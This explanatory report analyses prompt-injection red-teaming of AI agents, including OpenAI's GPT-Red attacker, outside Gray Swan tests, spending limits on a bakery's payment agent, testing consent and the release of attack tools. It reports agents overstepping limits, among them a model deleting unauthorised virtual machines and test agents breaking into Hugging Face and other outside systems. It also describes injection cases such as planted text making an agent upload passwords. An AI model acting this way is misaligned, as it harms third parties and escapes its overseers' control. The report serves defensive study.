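The row for indirect injections also matters to the bakery's owner, whose main worry is a stranger's email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that these attacks succeed 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three versions. This is probably the exact figure behind "under 4%", and it is about 75 times the direct rate. The test leaves out the finished product's safeguards, which might lower the rate, but the figure is per attempt, so a persistent attacker could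 break far more than 4% of scenarios.

The scores of 50% to 89% come from attacks that OpenAI kept out of training. OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. It also set aside one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the entire area of agentic coding. The attacks in these sets were chosen because they had succeeded before, while the contest figure includes all of GPT-Red's failures, which would explain why GPT-5.6 looks so much weaker here. OpenAI adds that ambiguous tasks and grading errors can keep any model from scoring 100%, but nearly half of the attacks in the worst set still counted as successes.

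It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways. OpenAI ran a better-controlled experiment with a smaller model, which it trained against three kinds of attacker: a prompted model, a prompted model that could test its drafts, and an attacker that kept learning through self-play. The smaller model improved fastest and became most resistant when trained against the self-play attacker. The test somewhat favoured that result, since many of its attacks also came from trained attackers.

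OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks spread over several turns about as well as GPT-5.5 did. If newer models were simply harder to fool in general, resistance to these jailbreaks should have improved too. GPT-Red had practised relatively little on jailbreaks and long conversations. OpenAI calls these jailbreak results directional, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that training on GPT-Red's attacks did work and that the benefit was mostly limited to attacks like those GPT-Red had practised.

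### Whether the model became less useful

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for general ability and unnecessary refusals, and says the model's ordinary abilities were unaffected, but the announcement gives no figures for either kind of test. The bakery's owner would also want to know how often the agent finishes the user's task while under attack, which these tests may not measure.

The examples in the paper are encouraging. In one, a user asks how an item in Apple's accounts changed over a year, and text has been planted to make the model upload a file of passwords. An older model uploads the file and then answers the question. GPT-5.6 answers the question without uploading the file. OpenAI says it picked these examples at random, but a handful is too few to show how often such attacks succeed.

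The cheaper versions of GPT-5.6, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%), had slightly lower attack success rates than Sol. These small gaps may not be meaningful, or the weaker models may just fail more often when they try to do what the attacker wants.

### Learning the examiner's habits

In most of the tests in the table, GPT-Red wrote both the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on and the attacks that tested it. GPT-5.6 may therefore have learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks rather than attacks in general. OpenAI makes a similar criticism of earlier training methods, saying that models trained on a small collection of attacks quickly overfit to its patterns and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

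Three findings are reasons to take this seriously. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had mostly done well in their original tests. The PIPETTE experiment suggests that training on many attacks of a few kinds can leave an agent open to others. A fix can also create a new weakness, as it did when the early Claude versions that learned to spot attacks in tool results became more vulnerable to attacks in pasted text.

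OpenAI's answer is its held-out tests, in which GPT-5.6 did better than earlier models against stronger attacks than those in its training, on new datasets, and on agentic coding, which this training didn't include. So it can't just have memorised particular attacks. But all the attacks in these tests came from GPT-Red, so the model may have learned to recognise GPT-Red's style. Ruling that out would require attacks from another source.

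GPT-5.6 resisted every replayed human-written attack from the public contest. This perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody adapted the attacks to GPT-5.6. The attacks also now rarely work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, so a model evidently doesn't need GPT-Red's help to pass this test.

Older tests give modest support, though their attacks are static. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 resisted 42.3% of a set of known attacks delivered through search results and tool outputs, while GPT-5.4 resisted 69.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 91.0%. GPT-5.6 also improved on attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which people try to talk a model out of a password. These results make it unlikely that the whole gain is specific to GPT-Red's style of attack.

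OpenAI designed better jailbreak tests for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Half of the fixed jailbreak prompts in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come from an attacker that wrote none of the training data. A model that had only learned to resist the attacker it was trained against should do clearly worse on that half. OpenAI reports high refusal rates on these tests overall. It also tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns, which it describes as quite different from those used in training. Astra did better against them than earlier models had. These tests answer the objection more directly than anything published for GPT-5.6, but they cover users seeking forbidden content, not strangers writing to an agent.

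### An outside test of the same models

The best outside evidence on injection comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and runs contests for attackers. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 selected attacks from its 2026 contests, covering coding, computer use and other tools. OpenAI published the results, so they are independent in who supplied the attacks but not in who reported them. They can be set beside OpenAI's own test with GPT-Red:

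| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's indirect attacks, success per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18-fold |
| Gray Swan's attacks, estimated success within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3-fold |

Astra is harder to attack in both tests, but the improvement is six times as large when the attacks come from GPT-Red, the kind of attacker Astra trained against.

Part of this could come from counting differently, since rates within 15 attempts tend to shrink more slowly than rates per attempt. To check, we can convert Gray Swan's figures into rates per attempt, assuming that every attempt has the same independent chance p of success:

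p = 1 − (1 − rate within 15)^(1/15)

This gives about 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6% for Astra, which is about 3.5 times lower. So counting explains little of the gap, although the assumption is crude because successes usually cluster in certain scenarios.

We would expect this gap if a model partly learns the habits of the attacker that tests it. The gap could also arise because Gray Swan selected its attacks and included computer-use scenarios, where agents may be weaker. However, Astra had its safeguards on in Gray Swan's test, which should have made its improvement look larger. A reasonable reading is that much of the gain on GPT-Red's attacks is lost against other people's attacks, but a worthwhile part remains. A threefold drop in successful attacks is still a good result for one model generation, but a customer who saw only the company's own test, with its eighteenfold drop, would expect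 far too much.

No published result covers the harder case of an outside team with its own adaptive attacker and plenty of practice on GPT-5.6 or Astra.

### What Anthropic and Google report

Anthropic's system cards also report tests with adaptive attackers. SuperAlign, an unofficial blog, reproduces results for Claude Opus 4.6 from an automated attacker called Shade. When Opus 4.6 worked as a coding agent with only terminal tools, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When it operated a computer through the screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The scenarios differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the model appeared far more vulnerable when operating a computer through the screen than when coding.

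Later models did much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, another unofficial summary, describes a test of Claude Mythos Preview by Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute in which single attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time and the rate stayed near zero with 100 attempts. Anthropic then reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. A commentary on the next system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, notes further improvement against indirect injection.

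For coding agents, Digital Applied (2026) quotes a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Anthropic's June 2026 models, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Each scenario had 200 attempts. If these are rates per attempt, 0.41% could mean that about one scenario in 250 breaks every time, or that most scenarios break once, and a developer would respond to those very differently. The results also don't show how much of the improvement came from training on attacks found by an automated attacker, rather than from better models or other data.

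Google has described its repair cycle in more detail, though mostly for older models. Google DeepMind (2025) said that its automated red-teaming system constantly attacks Gemini. According to SecurityWeek, Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on many scenarios containing the attacks this system had found, teaching it to ignore the planted instructions and carry out the user's request. Google also tested adaptive attacks against the defences of Gemini 2.0, and they had a higher success rate in 16 of 24 cases.

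More than a year later, Google's own attackers still succeed against Gemini. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon resisted weaker attackers almost completely, but not copies of itself that kept trying. Retraining has raised the skill and persistence an attacker needs, but the next generation of attackers will be more skilled and more persistent.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

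Many people who work on prompt injection, including David C, therefore think that companies should plan for some attacks to succeed. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Google DeepMind as expecting that protection will require "defenses in depth", with some at every layer of the system. Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that OpenAI now compares injection to the social engineering of employees. The comparison is useful. A bank trains its clerks to recognise fraud, but also limits how much any clerk can pay out alone, because someone will eventually be fooled.

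The bakery example shows how the two approaches combine. The expected loss from one hostile email is the chance that it works times the amount that could be stolen. Suppose the account holds 20,000 euros and hostile emails succeed as often as GPT-Red's attacks did on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Suppose also that the owner always catches a false payment when the bank asks for confirmation, so the 500-euro hold caps the loss at that amount.

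| Model behind the agent | Without the hold | With the hold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (3.77%) | 754 euros | 19 euros |
| GPT-6 Astra (0.21%) | 42 euros | 1 euro |

These are not forecasts, since few criminals have anything like GPT-Red. In this example the hold alone does more than the better model alone, though the reverse would be true if the account held only 5,000 euros. Using both is far better than using either alone, because the two reductions multiply.

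The stronger argument for limits is that they don't depend on anyone having thought of the attack. A new class of injection could suddenly raise the chance of success from 0.21% to 95%, as the imitation attacks did for GPT-5.1, but it couldn't change the bank's rule. The limits do have to be well chosen, because an attacker who knows about the hold could ask for ten payments of 499 euros. The bakery therefore also needs a limit on the daily total.

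Limits also protect against mistakes that involve no attacker. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond users' requests more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it deleted three others. A permission that covered only the three named machines would have prevented this, but training against hostile emails would not.

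Some apparent limits are only instructions. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy, a text that tells the model when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI tested its effect in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted how often the agent made an unauthorised transaction:

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
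| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Adding the policy to the older model helped almost as much as replacing the model. The policy is only a page long, and any company that builds agents can write one. But it didn't reduce data leaks by Astra, which went from 4.3% to 4.5%, and it works only as long as the model follows it. An injection that overrides the user's instructions might override the policy too. The bank's software, by contrast, enforces its hold whatever the model does. TechRepublic recommends this kind of check for every tool call, with human approval for payments, data exports and deletions.

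Strict limits make an agent less useful. If the owner must confirm every flour bill, the agent saves little time, and an owner who gets 30 confirmation requests a day will soon approve them without reading. Some harms also require only ordinary permissions. An agent allowed to read mail and write summaries can leave out an urgent message, and an agent allowed to answer customers can send one customer's address to another. Spending limits don't prevent these harms, so the main protection left is the model's own resistance to attacks.

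So limits on the agent matter most, except against harms it can do with permissions it needs, where retraining matters more. The attacker model helps with both. The bakery's software company can't retrain its model, but for each successful attack email it can check which permission made the theft possible and whether the agent needs that permission to pay the flour bill.

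## Permission, containment and disclosure when a model attacks a live product

The bakery's software company has to attack its own agent to find out which permission made a theft possible. Little can go wrong if it attacks a copy with an invented inbox and pretend money, but a copy may differ from the product. OpenAI practised on a simulation and then attacked the vending-machine agent itself. A live test can move real money and affect people who never agreed to it.

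### A developer testing its own agent

A developer that owns the model, the harness and the attacker can authorise its own tests, and no other provider's terms apply. Anti-hacking laws mainly punish unauthorised access, so the developer has little need for a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers.

However, the developer can consent only for itself. If the test runs in the bakery's real inbox, the bakery's owner has to agree too, and a hijacked agent might send messages to the miller, who hasn't agreed to receive them. The simplest solution is for the developer to control both ends of every transaction, with a test bakery, a test miller and a bank account that pays into another account the developer owns.

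### A customer testing an agent built on someone else's model

The bakery's software company rents its model, so it can consent to attacks on its harness, tools and instructions but not on the model developer's servers. If it rents the attacker model from a different developer, it must obey two sets of terms. OpenAI's usage policies allow penetration testing, so a firm seems to be allowed to attack its own agent.

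A provider may ban an account even if the tester has written permission, because thousands of hostile emails look the same to the provider whether a tester or a thief wrote them. If the software company runs its tests and its product from one account, a ban could also shut down the agent for every customer, so the company should test from a separate account and tell the provider in advance. OpenAI switched off its system for banning accounts when the UK's AI Security Institute tested its safeguards, but a small firm can't count on the same treatment.

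The bakery's owner is a customer as well. The owner can give a tester access to the inbox, but the software company owns the harness, so the tester needs the company's consent too.

### An outsider testing without being asked

Suppose a stranger emails the bakery a false invoice to see whether its agent will pay it, and plans to report the result. Nobody has consented, so this isn't red-teaming in the sense used so far, though the stranger may mean well.

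In 2022, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which connects companies with outside security testers, says the department's wording doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Testing for an injection that steals money probably has a better claim to protection than testing for biased advice, because the injection looks much more like an ordinary security flaw.

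Losing an account may be the more immediate threat. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws.

HackerOne (2026) offers companies a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it treats good-faith research as authorised, promises not to take legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports researchers if someone else pursues a claim. The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. If the bakery's software company adopted it, the promise wouldn't bind the model's developer.

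HackerOne has separate safe harbours for ordinary software and for AI. The first is on by default for new programmes, while companies have to opt in to the second. A tester who attacks an agent may need both, since an attack can combine a hijacked model with a conventional software bug. Neither changes which products a company has opened to testing. But a company can't decide alone that a tester acted in bad faith, and it can't withdraw the protection afterwards. This helps a tester whose attacker model has done something unexpected. The tester must still work in a way designed to avoid harm, which is hard to claim if the model was left running unsupervised.

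Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, is stricter about method. Researchers may do only the minimum needed to prove that a flaw exists, and must not copy out or delete data. Search methods that need hundreds or thousands of queries are hard to reconcile with the first rule. An outsider could develop the attack on a private copy and send the live product one email, but would miss any attack that works only on the live product.

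Bug bounty programmes impose further constraints. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), from a small project that builds automated testing tools, looked at the 590 programmes visible to a logged-in researcher in May. It argues that, besides finding bugs, an AI tester must now follow a written conduct policy and avoid spoiling the programme for the next researcher. None of the papers its writers had read on such agents dealt with these requirements.

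### What can go wrong during the test

A successful attack on a live agent causes some of the harm the test was meant to prevent, because it succeeds by making the agent do something harmful. The tester can return a payment sent to their own account, but nobody can unsend an email or recover a deleted invoice that the bakery hadn't copied. Capping the account balance, keeping backups and blocking outgoing mail would limit the damage. Blocking mail is especially important when testing injections that copy themselves, because one reply to the miller could spread the injection to another company's agent.

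Leaks are harder to reverse. If the agent reveals the real customer list, the names may end up in the records of the attacker model, the judge and the companies that run them. HackerOne notes that some privacy laws are unclear about what counts as a reportable data breach, and that a clear statement of authorisation may help distinguish research from a breach. Filling the test inbox with invented customers avoids the problem.

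The attacker model may also go beyond its task. In *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Muncaster (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents attempting a cybersecurity challenge set by the AI Security Institute took unsanctioned action on the internet against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried prompt injection on strangers' AI systems. Another left public offers to collaborate, and other agents found and used what it had left. The institute doesn't think anyone came to harm.

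If each run had an independent 10-in-122 chance of causing an incident, a tester who did 20 runs would have about an 82% chance of at least one (1 − (112/122)²⁰). This is only a rough guide, because the agents influenced one another and the conditions were unusual. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that block malicious activity. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet, the tasks were close to impossible, and the monitoring wasn't designed to watch the runs in real time.

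These agents weren't red-teaming another agent, but red-teaming a well-defended agent may create similar conditions. The company wants a persistent attacker, may remove the safeguards that make it refuse, and may set an impossible goal. Those conditions give a capable model a reason to look for another route.

Such incidents have already reached other companies. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) says Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models entering outside systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation for which OpenAI had intentionally reduced their safeguards. The models took tens of thousands of actions over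 a weekend. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was responsible but not which model it used. Test traffic should therefore identify its owner wherever that doesn't spoil the test, so that a victim knows whom to call.

The AI Security Institute concluded from its own incident that testers should have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It also concluded that they should monitor runs live, block actions outside the task, and design tests assuming that a capable model may exceed its instructions.

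Prompt injection tests can usually be much safer than the institute's test, because the attacker model only has to write. It can give its draft email to the test software, which puts it only in the permitted place. An attacker model with no internet connection, no passwords and no way to run programs has few ways to act outside the test. If it needs tools, software it can't change has to enforce the limits, as with the bank's hold.

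The attacker model and the judge are also at risk from what they read. *Double Agents* (AI Now Institute, July 2026) reported that attackers could turn agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI against their own users through the material those agents were checking for security flaws. Similarly, a real bakery inbox may already contain a criminal's prompt injection, and an attacker model that reads the inbox to plan its test could obey it. Both models therefore need limits at least as tight as those on the agent under test.

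The AI Now Institute goes further and advises against any agent that reads untrusted material while it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. It doesn't think human approval solves the problem, because people under time pressure approve too readily. This advice would rule out an attacker agent with full access to the software company's network. It applies less strongly to one that drafts emails on an isolated machine, as long as the software handling its drafts also treats them as hostile.

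### How findings reach the owner

A tester who fools the bakery's agent should tell the software company first, because the company can act fastest. The company should then report the attack to the model's developer.

OpenAI invites good-faith reports of vulnerabilities and pays for them through a bug bounty. In its terms, Anthropic forbids researchers to reveal a flaw to anyone else without notifying the company, but it supports eventual publication and asks only to coordinate the timing. When retraining will only partly fix a vulnerability to injection, it is unclear when to publish. A complete fix may never come, so a fixed deadline makes more sense than waiting for one.

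According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's outside testers record the input, the response, the kind of problem, its severity, and how they judged the severity. For an agent, the owner also needs the record of tool calls and the exact version of the deployment. An attacker model can produce thousands of working attacks that use only a few strategies. Sending the owner every attack would make those strategies hard to find, so the report should group the attacks by strategy and give one or two reproducible examples of each.

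Repairs can be quick when the tester and the owner already work together. In July 2025, CAISI found two new flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Its testers first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless, but then they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the whole chain worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Someone who had tested only the model, or only the software, would probably have dismissed the flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report.

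### Arrangements for outside testing

An owner can work closely with a tester it invites, as OpenAI did with the UK government's institute. From May to August 2025, the institute met OpenAI's teams roughly every week and sent them more than a dozen detailed reports on safeguards against biological misuse. It found attacks by hand and with automated methods. OpenAI changed its product, its enforcement and the training of its filters in response, and the institute then tested again. By the end, the institute found that developing a general attack set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have caught and banned an ordinary attacker. Only a test of the full product can produce this kind of result, because no one monitors the account when a copy of the model is tested alone.

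OpenAI also keeps a network of outside experts who apply to join. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI commissions the work and chooses who does it, and that some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. That may be enough time for an expert to suggest a new place to attack, but not to search it thoroughly.

Paid contests bring in far more people. Organisers can avoid most questions of consent by supplying simulated agents, as they did in the contest with 41 scenarios, but this makes the tests somewhat less realistic. They should also state in the rules whether contestants may use attacker models, since otherwise nobody can tell whether people or models produced the results.

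AI laboratories can also test one another's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety evaluations on each other's released models, and they published the findings in August. Each relaxed some safeguards so the other could run its tests, and Anthropic used an automated auditing agent for part of its work. The exercise mainly tested the models' behavior rather than the security of live products. Testing agents this way would solve two problems, because the owner consents and the attacker comes from a different training lineage.

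### What present rules require

The clearest legal duty is in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them using methods that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. The Act doesn't mention automated attackers, so a developer could comply by using human testers, though that may become harder to defend as attacker models become standard practice. The duty also concerns large-scale risks and falls on the model's developer, so it doesn't require the bakery's software company to test whether a stranger can steal the money meant for flour.

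American arrangements are mostly voluntary. Leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) on 29 September 2026. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee.

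Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted in December:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
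| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline. Neither Mascellino's summary of the accord nor the December commitments mention automated attackers as a testing method. An auditor might run a strong attacker model against each company's agents or only read the company's own test results. The difference matters because GPT-6 Astra's improvement looked much smaller when the attacks came from Gray Swan than when they came from OpenAI's own attacker.

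The accord may constrain attacker models in another way. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the planned controls are meant to stop models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A red-teaming model escaping its test would be a clear example.

An executive order of June 2026 set up another voluntary scheme. According to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, companies can give the government access to frontier models for 30 days before release so that officials can look for cybersecurity threats. Officials could then attack a model before the public has it, but the bakery's agent, with its own tools and permissions, may not exist until months later.

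*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two US representatives introduced in July 2026. The sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the bill. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. They would also have to report certain serious incidents, but only those that occur outside red-teaming or other structured testing. Because the Hugging Face break-in began during an evaluation, OpenAI might not have had to report it under the bill, even if the damage had been serious enough to qualify.

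## Whether attack tools should be released

Few companies can afford to train an attacker model like GPT-Red, so the bakery's software company has to test its agent with whatever others release. A thief who wants to rob the bakery can use it too. A laboratory that has built an attacker model can share several things, each with different risks, though people often treat the decision as a choice between open and closed.

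| What the laboratory shares | What an outsider can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Findings and scores | Learn which kinds of attack work, and how often | GPT-Red |
| A collection of attacks | Replay them until the target's owner repairs it | The attacks that AutoPI generated |
| Code | Search for new attacks, using a model of their own | PIMiner, garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo |
| Trained weights | Run a finished attacker on any target without paying for its training | What OpenAI withholds for GPT-Red |
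| Supervised access | Have the attacker test a target, without getting a copy of it | Shade, which the testing company Gray Swan sells as part of a managed service |

OpenAI has published GPT-Red's success rates, some examples of its attacks and an outline of its training. But SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that GPT-Red is not a product and will not be released. OpenAI says this is because it deliberately trained malicious abilities into GPT-Red and wants to keep them away from attackers while making its products more resistant to such attacks.

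Wang and colleagues shared more by publishing PIMiner's code. Anyone who downloads it still needs a capable model, because each part of PIMiner runs as a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic could close the account of someone who used PIMiner to attack strangers, though a good programmer could probably connect the tool to a different model.

Large companies also give away general testing toolkits. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists their owners and terms as of 9 November:

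| Toolkit | Owner | Licence | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | Scanning a model for jailbreaks, prompt injection and data leaks |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | Writing scripts for attacks that take several turns |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | Testing an application automatically whenever its code changes |

Both licences let anyone use, change and pass on the code. Promptfoo's free edition allows 10,000 test messages a month, enough for 200 in each of 50 scenarios, which is a decent start for a small firm. OpenAI owns Promptfoo, which is awkward because Promptfoo's users may be testing OpenAI's models or those of its rivals. But users can read the code, and OpenAI can't take back the copies they already have.

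Supporters of releasing attack tools argue that criminals can build them anyway, that defenders without a laboratory need them, and that nobody should trust results that outsiders can't repeat. The best evidence on the first two claims comes from penetration-testing software.

### What happened after the release of ARTEX

ARTEX is a free program that uses AI agents to break into computer networks. Sabin (2026) explains in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* that the user chooses a target and an objective, and the agents look for weaknesses, try them out, share what they find and change tactics when something fails. Its author published the code on GitHub in August 2026.

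Criminals and spies soon used ARTEX. *FBI warning* (Hays Post, 2026), which reprints an alert the FBI issued in November, describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed personal information about some 67,000 people. In another campaign, intruders went through a backup service and tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Sabin adds that the security company CrowdStrike saw one group target more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The alert coincided with a series of large outages, but Stanton (*What is ARTEX?*, 2026) found no evidence connecting them to ARTEX.

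ARTEX's developer removed the code on 8 October. *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'* (Cox, 2026) reports that the developer said the attacks ran "entirely counter to my original intent" and that ARTEX would become closed source.

ARTEX's author removed the code too late to stop it from spreading. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers used a shared icon to identify and count ARTEX control panels on the public internet. They found 8,427 between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. New panels rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal. Someone posted an English translation on the day the original disappeared, and GitHub users had copied it more than 6,900 times by 24 November.

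These figures show that an author can't recall code once other people have copied it, but they don't show that removing the code made matters worse. ARTEX was getting more publicity at the same time, and it might have spread even faster if the author had left it up. Many of the panels belong to researchers and red teams, and a panel that moves to another server counts twice. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the more than 1,400 panels in an earlier count were used alongside other malicious tools, which leaves the purpose of most of them unknown.

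ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, had the same experience with a similar tool. It bought the free program CyberStrikeAI in September and withdrew it in November because attackers were using it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) notes that a notice telling users to attack only systems they owned or had permission to test had done little good, and that independent copies remain available. ThreatBook warned that these copies might not be safe. Withdrawing a tool can therefore hurt honest users more than criminals, because it removes the trusted version but leaves working copies available.

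Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, says the agency attributes lower costs for attackers largely to software frameworks originally designed for red-teaming, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. But the agency says the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

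### How far the precedent applies to agents

ARTEX uses AI agents to attack ordinary computers. In most research on agent red-teaming, the attacker models instead write text that misleads other AI agents. Both can serve as red-teaming tools, but evidence that criminals misuse one kind isn't evidence that they misuse the other. The NCSC names ARTEX and five other frameworks, and the Italian and Swiss agencies give a similar list. None of these lists includes garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo or PIMiner.

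This is only mildly reassuring. Researchers could count ARTEX panels because each one displays the same icon online. A thief who used PIMiner to write an email to the bakery would leave no such trace, and the owner would see only a strange message and a missing payment. Misuse of these tools could be rare or just hard to detect.

A case from August 2026 shows that deployed agents have the weaknesses these tools look for. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), by a researcher at Pillar Security, describes a flaw in the repository where Google develops a toolkit for building agents. One AI agent sorted contributions from the public. Another had more power and accepted commands only from trusted project members. The first agent posted from a trusted member's account, so text in a public contribution could make it post a comment that triggered the second. An attacker could then have made a malicious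 change look as if reviewers had approved it.

A person planned this attack, wrote the text and developed it in a copy of the repository, although some reports treat it as an attack by one agent on another. It was a demonstration, not a crime, and no released attack tool caused it. Google made the repository more secure but paid no reward, since a project member would still have had to accept the malicious change. The case is therefore evidence that such flaws exist in real products, but not evidence about whether releasing attack tools leads to crime.

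Many crimes that involve AI don't involve a red-teaming tool. Google Threat Intelligence Group says it found a criminal using a "zero-day" exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believes was developed with AI. CyberInsider describes an intruder who combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of prepared instructions. Keeping attack tools secret would not have prevented either case, because the useful tool in both was a general-purpose model.

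ARTEX combines the two kinds of misuse, since it does nothing until the user connects a language model. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that it works with almost any model, including Claude and GPT, but that attackers mostly chose Chinese ones. The FBI says DeepSeek's Flash models are popular because they are cheap, capable and apparently lack safeguards when users describe the work as penetration testing. Without ARTEX, these models would still have helped criminals, but the criminals would have had to do more of the work themselves.

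To decide whether to release an attack tool, we'd need to know how much it adds to what the model already provides. Anthropic assesses something similar for its own models when it scores people who misused Claude from 0 to 100, based on the threat they pose, how much Claude contributed to the harm they intended, and the actual or possible impact.

### Whether criminals can build the tools anyway

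Some attackers can clearly build their own attack tools. CyberInsider reports that one criminal used a system of several agents to build and launch a large operation to steal passwords and other credentials in under six hours. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a single operator who ran 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries. Attacks on agents may be even easier to develop, because practice targets are easy to get. Wang and colleagues point out that the code of several popular coding agents is public, so an attacker can build a close copy and practise on it in private.

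But other criminals can't build such tools themselves, or don't bother. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complicated attacks on several targets at once. Its release would have made little difference if most of them could have built it themselves, but the NCSC saw attacks increase even though the methods were familiar. Convenience seems to matter more than new abilities, so a research program that requires its user to connect models and prepare scenarios is probably less dangerous than the same program with a simple control panel.

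The claim is weakest for attack models that are expensive to train. A thief could never afford training on the scale of GPT-Red's, but could afford to run the finished model or rent it from someone who did. OpenAI published an outline of the method, which leaves the training cost in place. Publishing the weights would remove that cost, which is the main obstacle.

Withholding GPT-Red's weights mostly protects the companies with the best defences. PIMiner achieved much of GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.1, so if the bakery's agent uses a model this easy to fool, a thief can already do well with public tools. The weights would probably help a thief more against well-defended agents, since GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder Codex scenarios after an ordinary GPT-5.5 had stalled.

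### Whether small defenders gain more than thieves

Whether release helps depends on how many companies repair what the tool finds. Suppose releasing a tool makes a successful theft from an unrepaired agent m times as likely, and a share r of companies use the tool to repair their agents completely. If nobody would have made these repairs otherwise, the number of thefts changes by a factor of

m × (1 − r)

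Release reduces theft only if this is below 1, so r has to be greater than 1 − 1/m:

| Increase in risk to unrepaired agents (m) | Share of companies that must repair |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 9% |
| 2 times | 50% |
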